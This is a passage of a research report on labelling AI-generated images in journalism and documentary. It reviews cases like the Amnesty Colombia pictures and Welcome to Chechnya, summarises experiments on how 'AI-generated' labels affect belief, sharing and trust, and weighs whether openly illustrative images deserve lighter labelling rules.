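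Re-creations in documentaries raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Martinez and colleagues write that some documentary photographers follow the strict rules of photojournalism, while others recreate scenes or mix photographs with fiction if it serves the story. Audiences therefore can't tell from the word "documentary" which rules apply. Viewers can often recognize a re-enactment by its actors and studio set, but a generated scene can copy the grain and shake of old film, so they need a clearer notice than they did before.

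AI can also remove detail to protect someone. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) follows activists who smuggle young people out of Chechnya, where they face torture or death because of their sexual orientation. Blurring the young people's faces would have hidden their expressions, so the filmmakers recorded the faces of 23 volunteer activists from Western countries and used deepfake techniques to lay these over the faces of the people in danger.

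In *Photorealism versus photography*, Hausken explains this by distinguishing between depicting a person and detecting one. The film still depicts its subjects as people with feelings, but nobody can use it to identify them. It presents its events, but not its faces, as records. The film explains this at the start, and the filmmakers styled the images to keep viewers aware of the disguise. Someone who saw only a short clip would miss the explanation but might still notice the styling.

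### How illustrations lose their label

Amnesty International had a similar reason for using AI in 2023, when it marked two years since the Colombian police violently suppressed mass protests. It published four AI-generated pictures of protesters and police, labelled as AI-made, with campaign slogans across them. Amnesty had real photographs from the protests, but said it wanted to avoid exposing vulnerable people by showing their faces.

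The pictures drew strong criticism despite the label. Critics argued that a human rights group that publishes invented scenes makes its real evidence easier to dismiss, and that governments could use the example against smaller local groups. This objection concerns whether people will believe Amnesty's later pictures, so it applies even if no viewer mistook these for photographs. Amnesty removed the pictures.

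Three of the four pictures each showed a single figure and resembled political posters, which people expect to be symbolic. The fourth resembled news photography and showed armed police dragging a distressed young woman down a narrow street towards the viewer. Hausken noticed that most of the criticism was about the fourth picture, but thinks people might have confused the pictures with photographs only on small screens.

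A picture can lose its label without anybody meaning to deceive. A thumbnail may crop out a label along the edge, and screenshots and platform uploads can strip out hidden marks. Someone who copies only the picture leaves its caption behind, as happened with Eliot Higgins's AI pictures of an imagined arrest of Donald Trump. LeeYouk describes the resulting tension, in which AI pictures can help people imagine an event that nobody photographed, but viewers can mistake them for records of it.

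An AI label can also be lost when a picture comes from a stock library, because the label may be attached to the library's listing instead of the picture. In 2023 Adobe Stock, a marketplace where contributors sell images, offered AI-generated scenes of the war in Gaza. Contributors had disclosed that the pictures were AI-made, and Adobe Stock included this in the listings, but some websites then published pictures from the library beside reports about the real war without disclosing their origin.

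Buyers usually treat stock photographs as decoration, and a generic picture of an office rarely needs more than a credit. But readers know from the news that there are ruined streets in Gaza, so they will naturally take a picture of smoke above one to show a real place. LeeYouk raises the further concern that if synthetic war scenes become more and more dramatic, viewers may underestimate real suffering because genuine photographs look less extraordinary.

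After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, an AI picture of a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy, spread on social media as an image of the disaster. When people pointed out that it was not a photograph, Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who had posted it, left it up because she thought it represented what victims were going through. She was defending as a symbol a picture that many viewers had taken as a record. The White House did something similar when it called the picture of Levy Armstrong a meme.

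The defence has some force, since thousands of people really had lost their homes. But a symbol of a disaster is openly presented as one, and viewers who donated money or blamed officials because of this child were responding to someone who did not exist. Anyone can offer the same defence for any invented scene of a real disaster, including the fake pictures of Trishuli Bazaar.

Professional newsrooms also make this mistake. In February 2026 the German public broadcaster ZDF used an AI clip in a report on US immigration raids. Fabricated videos of such raids were already common. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told Huamani that most of them probably came from accounts trying to attract clicks, and that some viewers who opposed the raids might be watching them as "fan fiction". Viewers of a news report, however, expect the footage to show what the reporter is describing.

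### A deliberate test of professionals

In 2021 the Magnum Photos photographer Jonas Bendiksen published *The Book of Veles*, which appeared to be a documentary project about a town in North Macedonia that had become known in 2016 as a centre of fake news production. He had photographed the town's streets and landscapes, but the people and animals in the pictures were computer-generated, and an AI system had written the text. He wanted to learn whether experts would notice.

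Reviewers praised the book as documentary work, and Bendiksen, who has called the project his "own little visual Turing test", did not immediately correct them. He then sent the whole series to Visa pour l'image, a leading photojournalism festival in Perpignan, France. The organisers offered him an evening screening and showed the work without knowing how he had made the pictures.

Bendiksen's test was not a controlled experiment. Nobody measured how long the viewers looked, and they had good reason to trust a Magnum photographer who presented his work as a documentary. The test mainly showed the effect of that trust. The organisers had the full-resolution files and plenty of professional experience, but they accepted the pictures as documentary because of the photographer's name and the form of the book. Bendiksen exploited the testimony that normally makes documentary photographs believable.

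A rule limited to AI-made images might also have missed the pictures, because the figures in them were computer graphics. India's definition, which covers any alteration by computer, would fit them better.

Expert viewers have also mistaken a real photograph for an AI-generated image. According to Martinez and colleagues, Miles Astray's photograph of a flamingo won two awards in the AI category of a 2024 competition. A year earlier, Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture of two women and turned it down. These cases suggest that juries seldom question whether a picture belongs in the category where it was entered.

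### Three features that predict trouble

The cases differ in who made the picture and why, but in most of them the picture looks like a photograph and refers to a real event that people can name, and any notice about its origin is outside the frame.

| Picture | Looks like a photograph | Real event or subject | Notice when people first saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House arrest picture | Yes | Levy Armstrong's arrest | None | Many people recognised the alteration; X post later carried a notice |
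| Enhanced Pretti frame | Yes, with visible errors | Pretti's killing | None in the Senate | Durbin presented it as a photo |
| Amnesty's front picture | Largely | Colombian protests of 2021 | On the picture | Criticism, then removal |
| Adobe Stock war scenes | Yes | War in Gaza | In the library's listing | Some websites dropped the notice |
| *Welcome to Chechnya* | Yes, with deliberate styling | Persecution in Chechnya | At the start, with cues in the images | Critical acclaim |

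These cases attracted attention, so they can't show how often photorealistic illustrations cause trouble, and many thousands probably never do. But they suggest how the features work together. Viewers can mistake a photorealistic scene for a photograph, and the name of a real event gives them a reason to believe it and act on it. If the only correction is a label outside the frame, a single repost can remove it.

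Amnesty's picture and *Welcome to Chechnya* show that a notice inside the frame is not always enough. Both concerned real abuses and used AI to protect people. The film replaced only faces in real footage and disclosed exactly what it had replaced. Amnesty generated the whole scene in the style of a news photograph, although it had genuine photographs of the events. An organisation that asks people to trust its evidence risks more than a magazine does by inventing a scene, even if it labels the scene honestly.

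Some dangerous pictures have only two of these features. The false storm map does not look like a photograph, but it resembles another kind of record that people trust.

An AI-generated image of an anonymous nurse above a health column has one of the three features. If the headline names a hospital, readers may take her for a member of its staff. If the caption with the words "AI illustration" also disappears when someone shares the article, the version most people see could pass for a photograph of that hospital's ward.

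## What labels do to belief and trust

An "AI-generated" label can change whether viewers believe the claim that goes with a picture, whether they trust its publisher, and whether they know how the picture was made. A label can change one of these without changing the others, and many experiments measure only one. Belief matters most for the fake pictures of Trishuli Bazaar, because people shared them as proof of what the flood had done. The generated picture of a nurse above a health column isn't evidence of any event, so labeling it may affect readers' opinion of the newspaper or the column more than their beliefs.

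Researchers have mostly tested realistic pictures that had already spread as misinformation, so their experiments are better evidence about false records than about illustrations. A few experiments did include AI pictures beside true claims.

### Process labels and harm labels

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how a picture was made, while a harm label, such as "misleading", warns viewers about its effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the picture. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated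 task, and then rated how strongly they believed its main claim.

In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), a "False" label by 0.23, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. These changes are modest, since a drop of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile.

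The second experiment, with 4,356 people, included banners that combined a notice about AI with a warning that the image could mislead people. These banners lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Each message also lowered belief by itself, and neither made the other more effective.

The "AI-Generated" label hardly changed people's stated willingness to share the post, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Neither drop was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment, which did not mention AI, reduced willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share posts because they find them entertaining or personally relevant, so someone can stop believing a post and still share it.

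Participants found the "AI-Generated" label much more informative about how the content was made than the "False" and "Misleading" labels. They also said it helped them judge whether the content was true, although it contains no information about that. Their inference was right only because every picture in the experiments was misleading. A reader who drew the same inference from a label on the generated nurse would doubt an accurate column.

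One of the test pictures came from an X post by Eliot Higgins, who first shared his images of Donald Trump's imagined arrest as illustrations. A label would help viewers who saw the picture without his explanation, but it would add little for followers who had read his post.

The effects could be weaker in everyday use. Some participants said they missed the banner even though they were looking at a single post, and all of them reported intentions instead of sharing anything. They also took part when few people knew much about image generators.

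Other researchers have found that a label can change beliefs about origin without changing other responses. In the two online experiments with political images in *It Works When It Works*, labels convinced people that humans had been less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it, but did not change how true they thought the image was or whether they intended to engage with it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that people could recognise a written policy message as AI-generated and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a nationally representative sample of British adults, labels on texts also had no significant effect on support for the policy described, although they made the texts seem less accurate and reduced interest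 in the policy.

If pictures work the same way, a clearer label would have done little to reduce the impression of guilt that critics saw in *Time*'s O.J. Simpson cover.

### True claims beside AI pictures

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested true claims as well as false ones. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts with realistic pictures to 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. AI had made half of the pictures, and half of the AI pictures and half of the human-made ones went with a true claim. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In the last group, a third of the AI pictures had no label and a third of the human-made pictures were wrongly labeled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not.

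| Picture | Claim | Example of a claim | Correct answers when people saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | More |
| AI-made | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Someone saw a previously unknown species in Chernobyl | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear difference |

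For false claims with AI pictures, participants were right 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. The losses elsewhere outweighed this gain. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also considered whether labels might make people think harder about every post, or at least about the labelled ones, but the results fitted neither possibility.

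To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, they used a formula from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that the person accepts, and z turns each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts both kinds equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious the participants were in general, these scores correspond to accepting roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The decline is tiny and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), but a measure against misinformation should have moved the score the other way.

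The true claims with AI pictures are the closest thing in this experiment to illustrated news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues made them by writing true captions for AI pictures that had spread with false ones. Lady Gaga's part in a television series does not depend on whether the picture of her is a photograph, so people who rejected the claim because of the label were mistaken. A newspaper that labels an AI picture above an accurate report risks having readers reject the report for the same reason.

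Two features of the experiment probably exaggerated that risk. The instructions asked participants to identify posts containing false claims, which gave them a reason to use any label as a clue, whereas newspaper readers are not usually looking for errors. The posts also did not present the pictures as illustrations. A caption reading "AI-generated illustration" might have reassured people that the claim did not rest on the picture.

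Labels also lower belief in true statements that have no picture. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work.

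Labels may even increase belief in false statements. The Debrief reports on research in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which an AI label on science-related social media posts made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. This conflicts with the results for false claims with AI pictures. The difference may arise because people who think of AI as knowledgeable trust its account of a scientific fact but have no similar reason to trust its picture of a riot.

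### Pictures without a label

Platforms label only some AI content, so viewers may conclude that anything unlabelled is genuine. Researchers first measured a version of this effect with fact-checks. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the others by about 0.011.

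*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. For each post, participants judged whether the event in the picture had happened.

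The process label and the harm label each lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat either label as a general signal to be careful. However, the harm label, "Misleading", came with a sentence that also mentioned AI, so the two groups received much the same information.

Seeing labels raised belief in the *unlabelled* pictures by 0.019, which is known as the implied authenticity effect. This was about a fifth as much as a label lowered belief in the picture that carried it. By these figures, labelling one fake would do more good than harm unless about five or more others went unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on a third of the deepfakes they identified, or two unlabelled for each labelled one. The comparison is rough, because the size of the effect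 may depend on how many labels people see and how long they have been seeing them.

Part of the effect is also desirable. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, which made people more accurate because those photographs showed real events. Belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two increases differ.

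The harm is clearer in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results, where people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. This would help someone who posts an old photograph of a foreign flood as news from Nepal, because the photograph would correctly have no AI label, and viewers may take its absence as a sign that the caption is true.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they added "Verified" marks to some true headlines, presumably because viewers could then see that an unmarked headline had not passed a check. Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label could work similarly, but it would not expose the old flood photograph, because a camera did take it.

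These experiments used pictures that could pass for news photographs, so they don't show whether viewers draw any conclusion from an unlabelled cartoon, which they can see is not a photograph.

### Trust in whoever discloses

Most of the evidence that disclosure lowers trust comes from fields other than news. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, notes that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected the use of AI. According to LeeYouk, it also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so making labels compulsory would probably not prevent the loss of trust.

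Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as less proper. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* gives a similar explanation: people assume humans do certain kinds of work and see AI use as breaking that norm. A newspaper might therefore lose less trust over an AI icon in a chart than over an AI picture where readers expect a photographer's work, but the 13 experiments did not test this.

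In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) ran an online experiment with 1,171 people. Some saw real photographs, and others saw AI-generated news images with one of several disclosures. One disclosure explained that the newsroom had used AI to protect victims' privacy, another that it had done so to save money, and a third was a disclaimer with no explanation. People responded best to the privacy explanation, and perceived legitimacy again accounted for the difference. But under every disclosure, people who saw AI images trusted the news organisation less and were less accepting of AI in journalism than people who saw real photographs.

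This result suggests that when a newsroom uses a symbolic AI picture to avoid exposing a victim, a caption giving that reason would reduce trust in the newspaper less than "AI-generated" alone. However, Li and Lu compared AI images with real photographs, while an editor protecting a victim usually chooses between an AI picture, a drawing and a stock photograph of a model. Readers might trust the newspaper at least as much with the AI picture as with the stock photograph.

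More information about AI use does not always increase trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, and it also led fewer people to subscribe. Both kinds made people check the sources more often. The detailed disclosure covered matters such as human oversight and accountability, whereas the privacy explanation in Li and Lu's experiment gave a reason readers could sympathise with. A short reason may therefore be more useful than a long description of the process, though Prajod's sample was small and her study concerned AI's role in writing, not images.

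Trust in a publisher can also differ from trust in its pictures, as it did among the 15 viewers who tried LeeYouk's prototype feed. For a picture that its maker had declared to be a hypothetical airstrike, they gave average scores out of five of 3.40 for comfort with the disclosure and 2.47 for trust in the picture. An honest disclosure of an invented scene ought to work this way, since viewers should neither think worse of the person who posted it nor believe that the airstrike happened.

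### Knowing where a picture came from

A label's effect on belief and trust depends on viewers noticing it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* that many do not. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation about protests in California. Some saw it with a news agency photograph, and others with an AI-generated picture that closely matched the photograph. Half the pictures of each kind had a credit line underneath, naming the photographer or the AI tool.

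Afterwards, Adena and colleagues asked whether the image was AI-generated. Without a credit, 47.2% of people who saw the photograph and 45.8% of those who saw the AI picture said yes. With a credit, the figure fell to 42.9% for the photograph and rose to 51.6% for the AI picture. Nearly half of the people who saw the AI picture with the credit "AI-generated image" therefore said that it was not AI-generated, although readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. This result seems to support Sisi Wei's proposal that viewers should get the right impression from a glance at the picture, without help from the caption.

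Viewers who do read a label have little means of checking it. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at AI-generated and real faces, some with labels that gave the wrong origin. The measured brain responses did not differ between AI-generated and real faces, but they did change with the label. The small sample limits this evidence, but it fits the credit-line results, in which people could not tell the photograph from its AI copy.

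Adena and colleagues also told participants that they could sign up for a newsletter from The Conversation. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, with no significant difference between the photograph and the AI picture or between credited and uncredited pictures. The experiment was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but not smaller ones.

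People who *thought* that the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the publication as less accurate and trustworthy. This was true even of people who had seen the real photograph. One participant who noticed the caption's credit to an AI tool wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated". Altay and Gilardi found the same assumption with headlines.

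Adena and colleagues conclude that believing a picture is synthetic makes readers think less of the publication. The effect could also run the other way. They asked about the picture only after people had decided on the newsletter, so someone who disliked the article may have been more inclined to suspect its picture. There is good evidence that people judge art this way. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to attribute a picture to a human if it was their favourite, and this held equally for AI-made and human-made favourites.

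Adena and colleagues partly answered this objection by looking only at the differences in belief that the randomly assigned labels caused. People who thought the picture was AI-generated because of a label rated the publication lower. The estimated effect on newsletter sign-ups was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

The picture in this experiment was a record, as this report uses the term. It appeared where a news photograph would, and Adena and colleagues chose it because it was informative about the protests rather than decorative. Readers might care less about the origin of a decorative picture beside an opinion column, but the experiment did not include one.

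### Illustrations, drawings and audience opinion

No published experiment seems to have varied both whether an AI picture carries a label and whether the publisher presents it as an illustration or a record. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) comes somewhat closer, since it varied both the stakes of an image and the detail of its label, but the stakes don't determine whether an image is an illustration or a record. None of the label experiments on news or social media described here compared photorealistic AI pictures with drawn ones, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately chose only realistic images.

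A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers would show the generated nurse to some readers as a photograph of a named hospital's ward and to others as an illustration of tiredness, each with and without an AI label, and then repeat all four versions with a drawing. They would need to ask separately whether readers believed the article, trusted the newspaper and knew how the picture was made. Existing results suggest that the label would reduce belief that the ward scene was real. It might also reduce belief in an accurate article beneath the illustration, and nobody knows whether the word "illustration" would prevent that.

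A label on a drawing like the one of the lonely dinner table has no false claim to correct, but research on art suggests that it can make people enjoy the picture less. Dibia cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when told that AI had made them. Chen and colleagues list several other experiments with similar results. These experiments apply to illustrations better than the misinformation studies do, though people judging a painting may care more about its maker than people glancing at a picture above a column.

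Surveys suggest that audiences distinguish between kinds of AI images. MediaPost's *The AI Comfort Zone* reports on a study by RMIT University in Australia, in which readers' comfort with AI in journalism depended partly on whether it was used to represent "real life" through photorealistic images and video. Only 28.3% were comfortable with journalists using AI to create background footage, but 60.3% were comfortable if journalists disclosed this and limited what the footage showed. Because both conditions were added together, the rise cannot be attributed to disclosure alone.

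Australia's ADM+S Centre reports that most participants in research by RMIT researchers accepted AI-made icons for an infographic but were quite uncomfortable with an AI avatar presenting the news. The same account shows 12 opinion columns from *The Daily Telegraph*, an Australian newspaper that often illustrates columns with AI pictures, some more photorealistic than others. Readers' reactions to those columns would be useful evidence.

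Czech surveys, by contrast, found no clear consensus about AI images (Lábová and Součková, 2026). Audiences place great value on photography in the news, even when a photograph is only illustrative. A considerable share accept AI images as illustrations of events that nobody documented, most often in stories about economics, climate or healthcare. They would probably accept the generated nurse, though people who approve of a type of picture in a survey may not trust a newspaper after seeing one.

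Some audience research does not show whether people view AI illustrations differently from AI images presented as records. For *Reality Re-Imag(in)ed*, Strikovic and Cools (2025) held four focus groups with 25 people in the Netherlands in October 2024. Participants had seen few AI images in the news but worried a great deal about misinformation and the loss of a shared reality. They discussed AI images in general without seeing any examples, so many probably had photorealistic fakes in mind. Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI* describes a 2025 survey in six countries, in which 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 21% with AI news that a person had overseen. Those figures concern news as a whole, so they are not evidence of opposition to AI drawings.

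Some people distinguish illustrations from records without prompting when they consider specific pictures. LeeYouk asked two content creators and four social media users to act as news editors and write disclosures for three AI images. One participant distinguished photorealistic fabrication from illustration, another wanted stronger labels on realistic images, and a third proposed a large, faint watermark across a war picture. Six people cannot represent the public, but their suggestions resemble newsrooms' own rules.

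Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held five focus groups with 18 people before their experiment. One participant would not mind if images of harmless subjects had no label ("If it's a dog, if it's a pie, if it's a car") but wanted labels on images of politicians and global events. Others discussed similar distinctions but found it hard to decide which images would need a label, and they worried about images that might upset only a few people. Most participants eventually concluded that every AI image should have a label.

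## Should illustrations have a lighter rule

Some analysts and campaigners disagree with most of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants, who thought every AI image should have a label. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, argues that the EU's labelling duties should not cover pictures that carry no risk of deception. CCIA, a technology industry association with an interest in narrow duties, published the paper. The human rights group WITNESS took a similar position in November 2025, when it asked the Indian government to exempt artistic, satirical, journalistic, educational and research uses of AI that "clearly communicate their context".

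The case for a lighter rule rests on four premises:

1. Visible labels exist to prevent false beliefs about what happened.
2. Openly illustrative images cause no such beliefs.
3. Labelling them has costs, because it dilutes the warning on images that do deceive, lowers trust in honest publishers and burdens expression.
4. The people who apply the rule can tell openly illustrative images from records.

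If all four premises are true, illustrations should be exempt from visible labels or carry lighter ones. The argument does not extend to hidden marks. A watermark in the dinner-table drawing doesn't distract readers or make them doubt the newspaper, so the harms in the third premise do not arise. Barata Mir would also exempt harmless generic images from the tool maker's duty to add machine-readable marks, but he would need a separate argument for that, perhaps about the expense to companies.

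### What a label is for

Official explanations of labelling mostly support the first premise. The European Commission says the EU duties are meant to reduce deception and fraud. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports a similar account from Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, who says the aim is to stop false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting users' experience.

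But in the same passage, the Commission writes that knowing whether content came from AI helps people make informed decisions, and it mentions personal autonomy, consumer protection and intellectual property. Henna Virkkunen's "right to know" is broader still. According to eWeek, though, she added that the right matters "especially when such content can shape public debate", so even she seems to think it matters less for a drawing above a column on loneliness.

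Some people want to know whether an image is AI-generated because they care about artists. Two of the six people in LeeYouk's first round of interviews preferred human illustrators. Another enjoyed playful videos that were clearly synthetic but worried about people's livelihoods. A reader with these concerns could object to the dinner-table drawing without believing that the dinner took place. She might also falsely believe that an illustrator drew it, a mistake the first premise does not cover.

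Supporters of a lighter rule can reply that an "AI" icon serves this interest poorly, because readers can't learn from it whether an artist lost a commission or whether the newspaper's own illustrator used the generator. One of LeeYouk's interviewees, a new media artist, described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. The interviewee felt that a general AI label had overshadowed everything else the animator did. Readers would learn more from a credit line naming both the person and the tool, and it could sit beside the picture, where illustrators' names usually go.

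The right to know is a good reason to require some disclosure for illustrations. But it does not justify putting the same notice on a drawing as on a fake image of a flood, because a reader who wants to know who made a picture does not need a warning.

### Whether open illustrations mislead anyone

The second premise is close to true by definition. The real disagreement is about which images count as openly illustrative.

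Barata Mir would exempt a picture of someone walking on Saturn's rings, which nobody could mistake for a record of a real event. He would also exempt an artificial landscape with children running around, because it shows nobody in particular. This case is harder. Viewers could easily believe that the children exist, so the picture is not openly illustrative. He argues that this mistake does no harm, whereas the Commission treats realistic invented people as a possible source of deception.

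Audiences also differ in how readily they recognise an illustration, so a publisher that considers only its regular readers will overestimate how many people do. The Republican consultant Zach Henry thought grandparents might miss the joke in the White House's altered arrest picture, and one of LeeYouk's interviewees found it hard to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage.

People also share images without their explanations, as happened with Eliot Higgins's pictures of an imagined arrest. This objection is much more serious for the generated nurse than for the dinner-table drawing, which people can recognise as a drawing without a caption. A publisher could test an image by removing the caption, shrinking the picture to phone-thumbnail size, and asking what a stranger would take it for.

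Someone who reposts the nurse as a photograph of a real ward turns an illustration into a false record, so on a test of purport the duty to label should pass to them. In the EU, however, a private individual who shares the picture has no such duty. If the newspaper had no duty either, nobody would be responsible for telling later viewers that the image is AI-generated. That is a good reason to label photorealistic illustrations when they are first published, even if the original readers understand them.

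A drawing can also mislead people about its subject, even when they know the scene is invented. For example, a generated cartoon of a real minister pocketing banknotes may lead readers to conclude that the minister takes bribes. An AI label would not correct that belief, and a human cartoonist could have caused it just as easily. Defamation law covers such claims, and under the Commission's guidelines, the lighter duty for satire does not excuse publishers from respecting other people's rights.

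### What labels on illustrations cost

Barata Mir warns that too much marking may cause "saturation and information fatigue" and so defeat the purpose of disclosure, though he calls for more evidence. This is plausible, because people learn to ignore a signal that rarely matters. But participants in the experiments on AI labels saw at most a few dozen posts, in one sitting. None of the experiments labeled hundreds of harmless images over several weeks and then measured whether people still noticed the label on a fake.

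He also worries that people read a label as a sign that the publisher meant to mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results for true claims support this worry better, though the effect could be smaller for a cartoon because people can already see that it is not a photograph.

One expert told Vandendaele that journalism requires transparency but that transparency is "not going to have any effect on trust". Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, which found that disclosing AI use lowers trust, are stronger evidence than one expert's prediction. But lower trust in a publisher is not always a harm. If readers think less of a newspaper because it has stopped paying illustrators, the label has let them act on their own values. The loss of trust is unfair only if it rests on a mistake, such as assuming that AI also wrote the article.

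The burden on expression is easier to observe. WITNESS points out that independent journalists with few resources use AI for editing, captions and translation, and that blunt labelling rules stigmatise them. India's draft rules would have required a label covering 10% of the content, which would have been hard to make unobtrusive on an illustration. The final rules require only a clear and prominent label. One of LeeYouk's interviewees, who made finance posts for an Instagram magazine, had used generative fill to fit pictures to a layout without disclosing it. The interviewee feared that people would see an AI label, assume the whole post was generated, and scroll past.

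Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, describes how Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, puts visible watermarks on free users' output and sells watermark-free output as a premium feature. Chinese law lets users ask for unmarked files but doesn't set a price for them. As a result, a hobbyist's cartoon carries a visible watermark while a paying company's advertisement may have none, regardless of how misleading either one is.

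Labeling rules also harm human artists. Qian reports that digital artists on Chinese platforms constantly struggle with notices that their work may contain AI, and that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they work by hand. She gives no error rate, so the scale of the problem is unclear. But a rule that covers drawings gives platforms a reason to look for AI in them, and the platforms' mistakes hurt the artists whom the right to know was supposed to help. If drawings were exempt, platforms would have much less reason to look.

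### Who decides that a picture is an illustration

A publisher knows whether it meant a picture as an illustration or as evidence, but it also has a motive to give the convenient answer. The White House called its altered arrest picture a meme only after reporters asked about it. Anyone caught with a fake could claim the exemption for illustrations in the same way.

Honest publishers also face uncertainty. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, found that several distinctions still require case-by-case judgement, including what separates a deep fake from ordinary editing and what counts as an artistic work. She expects some legal uncertainty to remain until regulators begin enforcing the rules. Barata Mir wants the lighter duty for creative works read broadly enough to cover advertisements, while the Commission reads it strictly.

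Platforms are in a worse position, because they have to judge from the file and whatever text surrounds it. Even an image's origin is hard to detect. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on genuine images that AI had partly altered. It is harder still to judge what an image purports to show, since two posts can present the same file differently.

One answer is to base the exemption on what the audience would believe instead of what the publisher says it intended. Under such a rule, the White House could exempt a picture as a meme only if viewers could tell it was a joke. Doubtful cases can be labeled, because an unnecessary label on the image of the nurse does less damage than a missing one on an image of a fake hospital bombing. Mistakes can also be corrected later. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to review substantiated reports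 of wrong labels and correct them without undue delay, as Philip Lee explains.

An exemption would not help a determined hoaxer much, since he can already leave the label off. It would give him an excuse, but a weak one if it covers only pictures that are obviously invented. The fourth premise therefore holds if the exemption is limited to drawings and impossible scenes that do not imitate a map, a court sketch or another trusted kind of record, but not if it covers anything the publisher calls an illustration.

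### A feed of 1,000 images

To see how much dilution there could be, imagine a feed of 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-made. Of those 300, 270 are illustrations and 30 are presented as records. Suppose that 60% of the images that require a label get one, which is close to the 61% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they uploaded marked files.

| | Label every AI image | Label only false records |
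|---|---|---|
| Images due a label | 300 | 30 |
| Labels applied | 180 | 18 |
| Labels on deceptive images | 18 (10%) | 18 (100%) |
| Images without a label | 820 | 982 |
| Deceptive images among them | 12 (1.5%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| AI-made images among them | 120 (15%) | 282 (29%) |

Both rules leave the same 12 fakes unlabelled. The share of deceptive images among the unlabelled ones is slightly lower under the narrow rule, but only because that rule adds 162 harmless illustrations to the group.

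The rules differ far more in how useful a label is as a warning. When every AI image must be labeled, nine out of ten labels are on harmless pictures, whereas under the narrow rule every label is on a fake. Viewers benefit from this difference only if they know which rule applies, and a notice that just reads "AI-generated" would look the same under both.

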